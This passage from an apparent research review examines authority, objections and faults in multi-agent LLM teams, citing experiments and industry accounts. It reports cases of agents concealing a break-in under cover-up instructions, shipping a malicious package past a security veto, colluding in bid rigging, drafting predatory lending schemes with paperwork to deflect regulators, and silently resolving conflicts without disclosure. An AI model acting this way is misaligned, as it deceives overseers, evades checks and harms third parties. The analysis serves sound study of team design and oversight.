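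The design gave rank little chance to affect conformity, though. GPT-5.4 wrote most of the scenarios, and its prompt required the authority to attach a social penalty to dissent at every level, including the weakest. Each level had its own 20 scenarios, so no policy appeared with both weak and strong backing. The opponents also had the goal of fitting in, which may have left little room for rank to increase conformity. YS removed that goal and the hints about group opinion in separate runs, and conformity still ranged from 52 to 92 per cent across models. So the conformity is probably real, but the experiment doesn't show that a leader has no more influence than a colleague. The policies are also matters of opinion, with no factual error for an agent to detect.

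A better test keeps the error the same and changes only the stated rank of the person it comes from. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports such a test on three small models, using questions from a medical licensing exam. Each prompt ended with a hint that a person of a certain rank favoured a particular wrong answer. The models had answered all of these questions correctly without a hint. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, Llama answered only 15 per cent correctly, Qwen 29 per cent and Gemma 34 per cent. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

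Joswin and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate the model's most likely answer at each one. In Gemma, the hints made no visible difference until layer 28, where the probability of the right answer fell sharply with the physician's hint and less with hints from people of lower rank. Before this layer, a simple classifier could identify the right answer from the model's internal activity, but afterwards it was right only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

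Their conclusion that authority erases the model's knowledge of the right answer is too strong. A classifier that does worse than guessing is still detecting something, probably the answer the model is about to give. In one printed transcript, Gemma correctly worked out which chemical values to expect in a patient's urine, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them, so it evidently still had the knowledge but didn't use it. The change inside the model also differed from question to question, and adding the average change had almost no effect. Developers therefore can't expect to reduce deference by removing one general "trust authority" signal.

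A physician's title is evidence about a medical question, so some deference to it is sensible. A title such as "team leader" is much weaker evidence of who is right, and it seems to have less influence. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed small models the answers of six simulated peers and sometimes gave one of the six an organisational title. Agreement among the peers affected the models much more than the title did. When the peers disagreed, the models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers without the title and 20.6 per cent with it. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9 per cent without the title and 65.0 per cent with it.

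Qu and colleagues also report a much larger effect of authority. When the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models became about 30 points more likely to switch to the answer those peers gave. But the untitled peers always gave a different answer, so the share of peers giving the titled peers' answer also rose, from one in six to five in six. The majority alone could have caused the increase.

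The most plausible interpretation is that a stated answer strongly influences agents by itself, and that a title adds to this influence mainly when it implies expertise. This would explain why "highly experienced" had a large effect in the clinic while "team leader" had a small one in the quiz. It would also fit Gong and colleagues' finding that receivers followed a wrong draft about as often when it was labeled "unverified tool output" as when it came from a teammate. But these experiments used different models and tasks, so a direct comparison of "leader" and "expert" on the same errors is needed.

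*Belief in Authority* (2026) criticises research on authority bias for using artificial interventions and measuring the effect only once. Most of these experiments also measure it only once. In a job that lasts several hours, a member could learn to distrust its leader after the first few mistakes, or get used to obeying.

### Objections that nobody makes

An agent that notices a problem may deal with it without telling anyone. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 1,383 runs in which an agent's memory contradicted its written procedures. Agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1 per cent of runs and stopped to ask about it in 5.9 per cent. In the other 89 per cent, they disclosed nothing. An instruction meant to settle such conflicts made agents more compliant but less likely to mention the conflicts.

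Much of this silence comes from agents acting through tool calls alone. Of the 887 runs in which an agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, 98.8 per cent had no accompanying text. In a team, such an agent could override a bad order and fix its own part of the job while the leader kept giving everyone else the same order. Designers could probably get more objections by adding a required field for them to each action than by adding a sentence permitting objections to the prompt. However, the models tested were Llama and GPT-OSS, and newer ones may produce more explanation.

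In the policy discussions run by YS, agents that stated objections when asked in confidence mostly kept quiet in the group. The researcher then had one agent admit to serious concerns and ask whether anyone else felt the same. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 per cent of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26 per cent for each of the other seven models, and in none for Kimi K2.7. When a leader hears one objection, the silent members may therefore still agree with it.

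A leader may influence members who don't know it exists. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compared flat teams with teams that had a hidden orchestrator. The ordinary members of both had the same prompt, which called them equals. Words that the researchers classed as protective were most common in the flat teams and least common under the hidden orchestrator. Counting keywords is a crude measure of whether agents protect anyone, but the difference can't come from members knowing their rank.

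Encouraging agents to object can also make a team perform worse. Heo (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put a disruptive agent into teams of four that prepared meals in the video game Overcooked. The other agents nearly always identified the disruptive one eventually, but the team recovered only when the message naming it also described what was going wrong. A prompt that told agents to identify the source of trouble helped in the hardest case, but made teams without a disruptive agent do 37.5 per cent worse. The disruptive agent was an ordinary member, not a leader, but the result supports the worry that telling agents to correct their leader would also lead to more mistaken corrections.

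### Whether objections improve the answer

Qu and colleagues tested how an agent that has already answered a question responds when others disagree. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their right answers when all the peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers when all the peers were right.

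The claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct rests on comparing these figures with a baseline in which the peers disagreed. In that baseline, the models abandoned 15.6 per cent of right answers and corrected 32.7 per cent of wrong ones, so unanimously wrong peers had an effect of 47 points and unanimously right peers only 19. But the baseline already favoured the right answer, because three of the six peers gave it and the others each gave a different wrong one. Without the baseline, the gap is much smaller. Under unanimous peers, the models abandoned 62.9 per cent of right answers and corrected 51.5 per cent of wrong ones. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also harder, which may explain part of that gap.

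The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen almost always gave way to unanimous peers, abandoning 95.5 per cent of its right answers and correcting 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones. Gemma rarely gave way, abandoning 18.4 per cent of its right answers and correcting 5.0 per cent of its wrong ones. Neither model was good at telling a valid objection from a mistaken one.

These rates can serve as rough inputs to the condition for correction permission if we treat the model that revises its answer as an exclusive leader, and its peers as the invented strong and weak members from the earlier calculation. The leader is right 80 per cent of the time without objections. Strong members offer a working correction for 40 per cent of wrong orders and object to 5 per cent of right ones, while for weak members both figures are 15 per cent. The leader accepts 51.5 per cent of the valid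 corrections and 62.9 per cent of the mistaken objections.

| Members | Always obey | Object to an exclusive leader | Override the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 81.6% | 84% |
| Weak | 80% | 74.0% | 71% |

This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the acceptance rates come from small models facing six unanimous peers who gave no reasons. The models also revised some answers without good reason, changing 25 per cent of them even when all six peers said they were unsure. Still, the calculation shows that a leader's final say offers little protection against bad objections if the leader can't recognise them. With these acceptance rates and a leader that is right 80 per cent of the time, listening to members lowers the success rate unless they offer valid corrections to wrong orders at nearly five times the rate at which they object to right ones.

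Prompting models to reflect before giving a final answer doesn't solve the problem. It cut the share of right answers abandoned from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent. Both shares fell by about 36 per cent of their original value, so the models changed their answers less often but were no better at telling when to change them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped models keep right answers when their peers all gave the same wrong one, but it made them less likely to accept valid corrections.

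### How leaders treat what members tell them

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on recent models. It tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in senior roles in three institutions, and varied the reports they received from their subordinates. The senior agents could open and search all the documents. The reports were written in advance, so the subordinates could not argue back.

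One task simulates how an academic conference chooses papers. Four reviewers assess a paper, an area chair makes a recommendation, and a programme chair takes the final decision. In the key condition, three vague reviews argue against the real conference's decision and one detailed review argues for it. A chair that weighs reasons should take the detailed review seriously. On average, programme chairs followed the vague majority in 48 per cent of cases, ranging from 20 per cent for Opus 5 to 71 per cent for GLM-5.3.

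Some of those chairs might have disagreed with the real decision anyway, so Xie and colleagues also showed the models only the paper. The models then disagreed with the decision 31 per cent of the time. The vague reviews therefore account for about 17 of the 48 points on average, but for none with Opus 5 and for 47 points with GLM-5.3. The chairs could recognise a better argument, but they gave it less weight as more reviewers disagreed with it. When two detailed reviews opposed two vague ones, the chairs tended to side with the detailed ones. In a smaller test with four models, they followed the vague side in 28 per cent of cases when it had a majority of two to one, 53 per cent at three to one and 62 per cent at four to one.

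This is a problem for a member who is the only one to notice a leader's mistake. It is also a problem for teams whose members all run on the same model, because the leader can mistake an error shared by three copies for three independent opinions.

Telling the seniors what their role required reduced how often they followed the majority from 48 to 28 per cent. But when the detailed reviews were in the majority and agreed with the real decision, the same instructions reduced the seniors' agreement with that decision from 99 to 91 per cent. Assuming the real decisions were correct, the instructions raise accuracy by 20 points when the majority is wrong and lower it by 8 points when the majority is right, so they improve accuracy overall only if the majority is wrong in more than about 30 per cent of cases.

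The programme chairs hardly ever corrected the area chairs, departing from their recommendations in 11 of 944 cases. When fuller instructions told them to override an area chair who had merely counted votes, they still did so in only 48 of 939 cases, and 28 of those came from one small Qwen model. Majority following fell by much more than these departures can explain, so most of the improvement must have come from better recommendations by the area chairs. The programme chairs seldom disagreed even though they outranked the area chairs and had the same documents, which gave them more freedom to disagree than most team members would have.

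Leaders did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In a second task, a judge had to rule on a real US Supreme Court case after one side's lawyer had misstated a procedural fact, such as the outcome in the lower court. Only 2.9 per cent of 3,832 rulings repeated the false statement as fact. Some models may have remembered the cases, but the result is still very different from that of GPT-4o-mini, which copied most of the wrong drafts it received. Newer models explain part of the difference. The judges also had a correct record and an opposing lawyer, and the error came from an agent ranked below them.

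The judges mostly avoided the error without mentioning it. They pointed it out in 9 per cent of rulings with basic instructions and 25 per cent with fuller ones. Opus 5 pointed it out much more often, in 53 and 84 per cent of rulings. A leader that silently ignores a member's mistake still gets the decision right, but the member receives no correction and may repeat the mistake.

A third task tested whether leaders pass on the limits that members attach to their claims. Witnesses in a parliamentary inquiry attached two limits to their main claim, such as a small sample or a short period. When the committee chair's report cited the claim, it dropped both limits 47 per cent of the time with basic instructions and 33 per cent with fuller ones. The human checkers disagreed widely about what counted as dropping a limit, so the exact rates are doubtful. Still, if a member objects by saying "this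 probably holds, but only for last year's data", there is a real risk that the leader will repeat the claim without the condition.

Live discussion may be no better. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a moderator began with a preference for one of two repairs to a faulty phone and heard from ten agents over five rounds. It abandoned its preference in three of four runs when a majority of engineers correctly opposed it, and in all four runs when a majority of non-experts wrongly opposed it. A difference of one run is too small to interpret, but in both cases the moderator seems to have responded to how many agents opposed it.

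A leader can also hear an objection and not act on it. In one case in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the orchestrator gave the whole implementation to a sub-agent labelled as being from the orchestrator's own model family. Another sub-agent supplied stronger safety evidence, but it could only read and review, and the dangerous payload stayed in place. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists 219 records in which the leader or the final step produced a wrong answer despite useful signals from the agents. These records show that the problem also occurs outside tests designed to provoke it, but because they are all failures, they don't show how often leaders ignore good advice.

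### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment with current models seems to plant errors in the leader's work and vary whether other agents are allowed to correct the leader. The 2024 household experiment varied this permission but planted no errors. Agachan and colleagues varied whether the Manager could send work back, not whether workers could correct the Manager. The programme chairs were instructed to override other agents, but those agents ranked below them.

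Records of agents overriding a leader without a planted error can't fill this gap. In *OptAgent* (2026), a system for managing buildings, specialist agents followed the orchestrator's plan in 82.7 per cent of test cases and were less accurate when they departed from it. The departures may have done harm, but specialists may equally have departed when the plan was bad or the problem was hard, in which case obeying could have been worse. Specialists that were larger models than the orchestrator departed more often, which fits either explanation. If researchers had planted the errors, they would know which plans should have been overridden.

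*AION* (2026), a system for analysing data over time, already explicitly allows its analysts to ask whether the orchestrator posed the wrong question. Its reviewers can also raise objections that block the work, and agents with lower-level roles cannot dismiss those objections. Running the same system with and without these rules would be a good test of giving agents permission to correct a leader.

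Such a test would need both right and wrong orders, with and without the permission, and a record of whether members noticed each error, objected, overrode the order and repaired the damage. It would also need many runs. If permission raised the share of wrong orders that members override from 30 to 50 per cent, the test would need about 90 wrong orders in each condition to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. If permission also raised mistaken overrides of right orders from 5 to 10 per cent, detecting that would take about 430 right orders in each condition. Testing only wrong orders would cost less, but it would almost certainly make permission look useful, because members would have no right orders to override by mistake.

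## How each structure spreads or contains faults and misconduct

A mistake does more damage when more agents act on it, so it matters where the mistake starts. In a team of 16 whose members can write only to their leader, a member's mistake reaches one other agent, which may catch it, while the leader's mistake reaches 15. In a flat team where everyone reads everything, any agent's mistake reaches the other 15. This suggests that a leader will contain its members' faults but spread its own. There is some evidence that leaders contain members' faults, but researchers have rarely tested teams with a faulty leader.

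### Faulty members under a sound leader

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of faulty agents in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing team designs and measured how much worse the teams did at programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the sizes of the losses are mainly of historical interest.

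The researchers introduced faults in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote an agent's profile so that the agent kept doing its job but added errors its teammates were unlikely to notice. In the other, a language model intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The other agents didn't know a teammate was faulty.

| Structure | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final output | Average loss |
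|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A debater, or a solver | A judge, or a critic | 5.5% |
| Flat | An assistant, or a programmer | A "user" agent, or a general assistant | 10.5% |
| Linear | A coder | A tester | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues think the hierarchy lost least because the agent at the top always saw several versions of the answer. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a judge decides, so a faulty debater still faces a sound opponent. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was responsible for the code, and the tester had no other version to compare it with. This is a good argument for having two agents do the same work, but a flat team could do that too. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a second answer from that of a judge with authority.

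The hierarchy's average also looks good because faults sometimes raised its scores. Of the 11 cases in which a faulty agent improved a team's score, eight came from the two hierarchical systems. An obvious error could prompt the other agents to send work back, and the revision then also fixed older mistakes. The exact losses are uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchy's as 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two kinds of fault, which doesn't fit an average of 5.5 per cent. But the three structures ranked in the same order with both models and both kinds of fault. Kim and colleagues' error-amplification figures are also better for centralised teams, though they measure wasted effort rather than wrong answers.

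The same experiment tested a remedy similar to correction permission. The researchers added to every agent's profile the ability to challenge teammates' messages. In a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, success at programming had fallen from 76.2 per cent to 43.3 with a rewritten coder and 40.9 with altered messages. With permission to challenge, it recovered to 70.7 and 72.0. When nobody was faulty, the permission lowered success slightly, from 76.2 to 74.6, which could be chance. If we take these figures at face value, the permission raises average success when the coder is faulty in more than about one job in twenty. This trade-off is much more favourable than in the earlier calculations for correcting a leader, probably because these faults were frequent and a failing program is fairly easy to recognise.

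### Leaders that are wrong on purpose

In the main tests, the judge or critic at the top always worked properly. Huang and colleagues made an agent that gives out tasks faulty only in a small side test on programming, which included one flat and one linear system but no hierarchy. The flat system scored 25.3 per cent when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 per cent when the agent following them was. The linear system scored 22.0 per cent with a faulty product manager and 26.8 per cent with a faulty engineer. The gaps are about seven and eight problems out of 164, so either could be due to chance, but in both systems the score was lower when the agent giving instructions was faulty, as expected. The label "flat" is also questionable, since one of that system's two agents existed mainly to carry out the other's instructions.

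*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own documents and tools and could reach the others only by message. In ten security scenarios, one agent had private instructions in a memo to cover up what had happened.

In one of these, the agent with the memo led the response to a break-in and isolated the wrong machine. An analyst checked its own records, named the right machine, and asked the lead to isolate it. The lead replied, "I cannot authorize changing the lead desk's containment target." It told the analyst to note the disagreement in a separate report, and the wrong machine stayed isolated. The analyst had done about as much as a member can do by objecting, but objections work by persuading the leader, and this one had instructions not to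 change its mind.

A refusal to approve was no more effective in a software release. A security agent ruled against the release because the release agent would not say whether it contained a known malicious package. The release agent, which had its own cover-up instructions, shipped it anyway. The release was supposed to require the security agent's approval, but the software didn't enforce this. In another release, an automatic comparison rejected an artifact that didn't match, and the release went ahead only after a later version passed. These are single cases, but they suggest that a veto can stop a leader acting in bad faith only if it is built into the tools.

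### Leads that don't ask, or don't wait

Even without bad intentions, a lead can keep its team's knowledge out of the result. In the legal scenarios of Shekkizhar and colleagues, a lead had to write a document such as a memo, and two to four specialists often held papers the lead needed. Only the lead could submit the finished work.

Many leads contacted nobody, although they could look up who was available. Whether they asked depended mostly on whether the assignment named the documents that the specialists held. One lead reasoned that the other agents had "no role in this deliverable". Another, comparing estimates of market share, said that an expert's report had not been provided, although a specialist on its team had the report and would have supplied it if asked. Someone reading the finished memo could not tell that the specialist had it.

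Other leads asked but submitted their work while a request was still outstanding, and the share of runs in which this happened rose with team size. One run on the same market-share job showed the bottleneck that theory predicts. The specialist with the expert's report was waiting for a colleague's figures before it replied, and by the time the specialist tried to send its assessment, the lead had finished.

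It is less clear how much a lead's failure to consult specialists lowers the quality of the work. Teams whose leads reached every specialist scored higher than other teams on the same scenarios, but the gap shrank among teams whose leads ran the same software, apparently because some leads are both better at the job and more likely to ask. Replacing the lead changed the scores, while replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. However, the lead writes the document that the graders mark, and longer documents score higher, so the scoring exaggerates the lead's importance. The scoring can also hide a failure to consult. The lead that never asked for the expert's report still scored 75 per cent, and the one that submitted too early scored 95 per cent.

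Making the software check may be more reliable than requiring the lead to ask. In the shared-order experiments, success rose considerably when agents could not check out until they had read their messages. A similar rule could stop a lead from submitting its work while a specialist is still preparing an answer. A time limit would keep one stuck agent from delaying the whole team.

### One planner for every robot

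A central planner that sees everything doesn't have to consult anyone, but the whole team depends on its understanding of the job. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which three simulated robots had to put a book, a fork and some soap in a tray, while a single language model tracked their progress and gave all the commands. The model counted a tube of toothpaste as one of the required objects. Once the soap was in the tray, it treated the job as nearly or completely done and kept telling the robots to wait for about eight steps. It then asked for the fork, which nobody had found, and the run ended three steps later. The robots only carried out commands, so none of them could point out that toothpaste wasn't on the list.

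In the distributed system that Yu and colleagues propose, each robot has its own agent, with its own memory and its own view of the house. The robots describe their abilities, suggest plans and elect a leader, which keeps the role until the end. The leader updates the division of labour after periodic discussions, but each robot chooses its own actions. "Distributed" therefore means a team with an elected advisory leader, not a flat team. These are the success rates in per cent when both systems ran on GPT-4o:

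| Kinds of robot | Central, fixed goal | Distributed, fixed goal | Central, goal changes | Distributed, goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 65 | 80 | 61 | 86 |
| Three | 53 | 80 | 36 | 74 |
| Four | 56 | 86 | 56 | 90 |

The researchers also closed off areas and added or removed robots during the job. The distributed system did better in 15 of the study's 16 comparisons. The central planner did better only when a team lost its drone, succeeding in 52 per cent of runs compared with 41 per cent for the distributed system.

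The distributed system used about 1.8 times as many tokens and made several times as many calls to the model. A central planner with the same budget could have checked its list of objects against the tray at every step, which would probably have caught the mistake about the toothpaste. So the comparison supports letting robots plan from their own observations, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the structure rather than the extra computation. One failed run also can't show how often wrong estimates lowered the central planner's scores.

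Removing the leader from the distributed system lowered success from 85 to 72 per cent when the goal stayed fixed and from 80 to 60 per cent when it changed, in tests with a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained for these jobs. The model had been trained on runs of the full system, though, so working without a leader was also unfamiliar to it. Who led seems to have mattered much less. When the researchers replaced half of the votes with random ones, success at packing objects fell by at most six points, and not at all when the goal changed. This fits the household experiment, in which electing leaders seemed to help even though the votes were often close to random. A mediocre leader does limited harm when its plan is only guidance. However, nobody gave the elected leader a false count of the objects, so we don't know whether the other robots would have noticed the error.

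### Organisations that behave worse than their members

The faults described so far make the team fail at its task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that succeed at the task by doing something they shouldn't. It compares single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

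Ten of the twelve tasks were requests to a consulting firm, based on real cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. In the organisations, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent had a list of the same roles and was told to simulate their discussion. Language models then graded each proposal on its business value and how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

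The other two tasks were software projects, in which a manager divided the work among coders who approved one another's changes. One program had to recommend news articles that would get many views, and false stories tended to get more. The other had to decide, on a limited budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Here the ethics scores came from the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

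The table gives the difference between an organisation and a single agent, in points out of 100:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
| News | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

In one consulting task, a bank made the most money from poorer and minority borrowers who paid late fees and kept refinancing, and it wanted more of this profit. The single agent refused to help target them and proposed fairer loans, which scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. The multi-agent organisation proposed marketing to low-income postcodes. Some of its agents raised ethical concerns, which led to a plan for paperwork to defend the scheme against regulators. Its proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

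Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics and very few for business, but leaving out the refusals removed only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap with Opus 4.1. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organisations' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for single agents. The effect is probably real for Opus 4.1, but it nearly vanished with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics with or without an organisation, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

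Hierarchy doesn't seem to cause most of the gap between organisations of agents and single agents. The researchers sampled 90 consulting organisations of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchical, flat and randomly connected ones. Hierarchies and organisations built around a central hub scored slightly lower on both business and ethics, but most of the gap appeared regardless of structure.

Dividing the work is a more likely cause. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents told to produce a financial projection or search the web did so without raising any. In the software projects, the coders tended to drop any limit that the manager had not written into their assignments. Members that see only their own assignments are badly placed to correct this kind of error by a leader.

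Agents that objected had little effect. In the consulting organisations, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objectors lost their influence without anyone overruling them. A flat team can evidently silence a dissenter as effectively as a leader can. In one of the software runs, a coder devised a strategy that maximised false stories and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it without comment, despite having written a more balanced method. Shen and colleagues report that adding reviews alone did not close the gap, which is unsurprising if reviewers mostly run the existing tests and approve.

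### Misconduct that starts with a few members

In another test, Shen and colleagues gave some of the agents in their consulting organisations prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents made an organisation's proposals less ethical, without a proportionate gain in business value. The ordinary agents often recognised the ethical problems but added wording to protect the client from liability instead of blocking the recommendations.

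A leader that accepts or rejects all the work could stop such recommendations, but only if it judges what the work would do as well as whether it passes the tests. If the leader also only adds caveats, the bad recommendation goes out with the leader's approval.

Without a leader, agents that object can stay out of misconduct but have no authority to end it. Shekkizhar and colleagues simulated a car market in which agents bought for different people, and prompted those agents to collude against the seller. An agent on a GPT-5.6 model and one on Grok 4.6 agreed that one would hold back its offers while the other bargained. Two Claude agents refused to join, and one of them called the plan "bid rigging", but the GPT and Grok agents still colluded. The same models colluded no matter which agent was selling, and none did so without the prompt, so the choice of model and the instructions seem to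 have mattered most here.

Shekkizhar and colleagues say that agents pursuing their tasks have already entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. They cite OpenAI's account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

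## Reports from systems in use and from transcripts

Companies that build agent teams have published accounts of much bigger jobs than any in the controlled experiments, with up to hundreds of agents working for weeks on one piece of software. These accounts can reveal problems that appear only at that scale, and failures that nobody set out to test, such as the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face. But they rarely have a control group. When a structure works badly, a company usually changes several things at once and then describes the version it kept. It also has an interest in publicising its successes, because it sells the models or the tools.

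### Equal agents and then planners at Cursor

Cursor, a coding-tool company, began with agents of equal status. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but some agents held it too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting for it, and twenty of them got through only as much work as two or three.

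Cursor then replaced the lock with a simpler rule. Any agent could read the file at any time, but the software rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work.

The version Cursor kept has planners and workers. Planners explore the code, write tasks, and can create sub-planners for particular areas. A worker picks up a task, finishes it without consulting other workers, and submits the result. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Cursor also tried an integrator agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

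According to Lin, hundreds of workers could then work on the same code with few conflicts. In about a week, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. In another run, they spent more than three weeks converting Cursor's own code from one web framework to another. The result passed the company's automatic checks but still needed careful review.

These figures show that the system can keep going, but not how much the planners helped. Lin doesn't compare the flat and planned versions on the same job, and the number of lines is a poor measure of a browser's quality. The claim in Fortune (2026) that such a team can mostly stay on track for days also comes from Cursor's own researchers. Lin also says the wording of the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software, so better prompts may account for some of the improvement.

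Still, the twenty agents waiting for a lock are good evidence that a flat team can waste most of its capacity. The planners probably helped because they had a specific job that no agent had been doing. Giving an agent a leader's title may not be enough, since naming a CEO made little difference in Anthropic's swarms.

Workers concentrate on their own tasks, so they are unlikely to correct a planner. Cursor relies instead on the judge, and on regular fresh starts to stop agents from drifting off course.

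### A compiler built without a leading agent

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how sixteen agents at Anthropic worked without a planner to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system.

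The agents couldn't message one another. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its teammates' changes with its own, submitted the result and deleted its claim. Conflicts between changes were frequent, but the agents usually resolved them.

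This system also used locks among equal agents, but it worked, while Cursor's did not. One likely reason is that each task had its own lock, so an agent that forgot to release one blocked only that task, whereas at Cursor every agent depended on the same file. The two systems also used different models.

Another likely reason is that the agents could use failing tests to decide what to do next. As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one, and nobody had to plan. Timid changes like those Cursor's agents made are also less likely, because a test keeps failing until an agent solves the problem.

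This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one huge task. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the agents' compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC, an established compiler. If the result failed, the fault lay in the random selection, which the agent could then narrow down. Each agent got a different selection, so they could look for different bugs.

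A person did much of what a leader would have done. Carlini wrote the tests, noticed that the agents were stuck, found a way to divide the work, and gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation. The project shows that a team can manage without a leading agent if someone prepares the work well. Preparation was unusually easy here because good tests for C compilers already exist, as does a reliable compiler to compare with.

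The tests also corrected mistakes. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change. The checks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The finished compiler produces slow code and still relies on GCC for some steps. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

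Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, writes that most designs in which many agents write code at once have seen little real adoption. At Yan's company, Cognition, which makes a coding agent, the designs that work let several agents contribute ideas but only one write at a time. The writing agent resembles an exclusive leader, but it need not be the one that decides.

### What the lead does in Anthropic's research system

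Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes, step by step, how a lead agent directs searches for information, a task in which agents can't overwrite each other's work.

Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The lead makes a plan and saves it outside its history, because the software cuts the history off at 200,000 tokens. It creates subagents and gives each one a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The subagents search at the same time and return their findings. The lead combines these and decides whether to create more subagents. Once it has enough information, another agent adds the citations.

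A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. The team answered a question about board members that the single agent did not.

The team also used many more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90 per cent gain may therefore come from reading more. Anthropic more or less agrees, and argues that separate agents are a practical way to read more than fits into one agent's history. The comparison didn't include a flat team, so it can't show whether having a lead helped.

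Early lead agents delegated badly, and some created 50 subagents for a simple question. One lead told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, so one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others did the same work on current supply chains. Anthropic fixed this mostly by changing the prompt, which now includes rules such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

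In the 2025 system, the lead waited for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them in the meantime. The subagents couldn't coordinate with one another either. If one detected that the lead had misinterpreted the question, it could report this only with its results. By then, the rest of the group might have based their work on the same misinterpretation.

Anthropic has since changed its advice on waiting. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends letting the lead continue with other work while its subagents run. On coding tasks, this shortened the average completion time at similar quality and cost, but the model still often waits.

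### How teammates can answer back in Claude Code

Members of a Claude Code agent team have more freedom than those subagents. According to Anthropic's current manual, any teammate can message any other by name without going through the lead. The lead creates a shared task list and can assign tasks, but a teammate that finishes one can also claim the next free task. The software keeps each task locked until the work it depends on is complete.

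A teammate can therefore object to an assignment by sending the lead an ordinary message, or warn the other teammates directly. Apart from the right to refuse a shutdown, the manual has no formal procedure for disagreeing with the lead, and no instruction to correct the lead. Teammates have their own tools and could probably act against an assignment, so the lead is closer to an advisory leader than an exclusive one.

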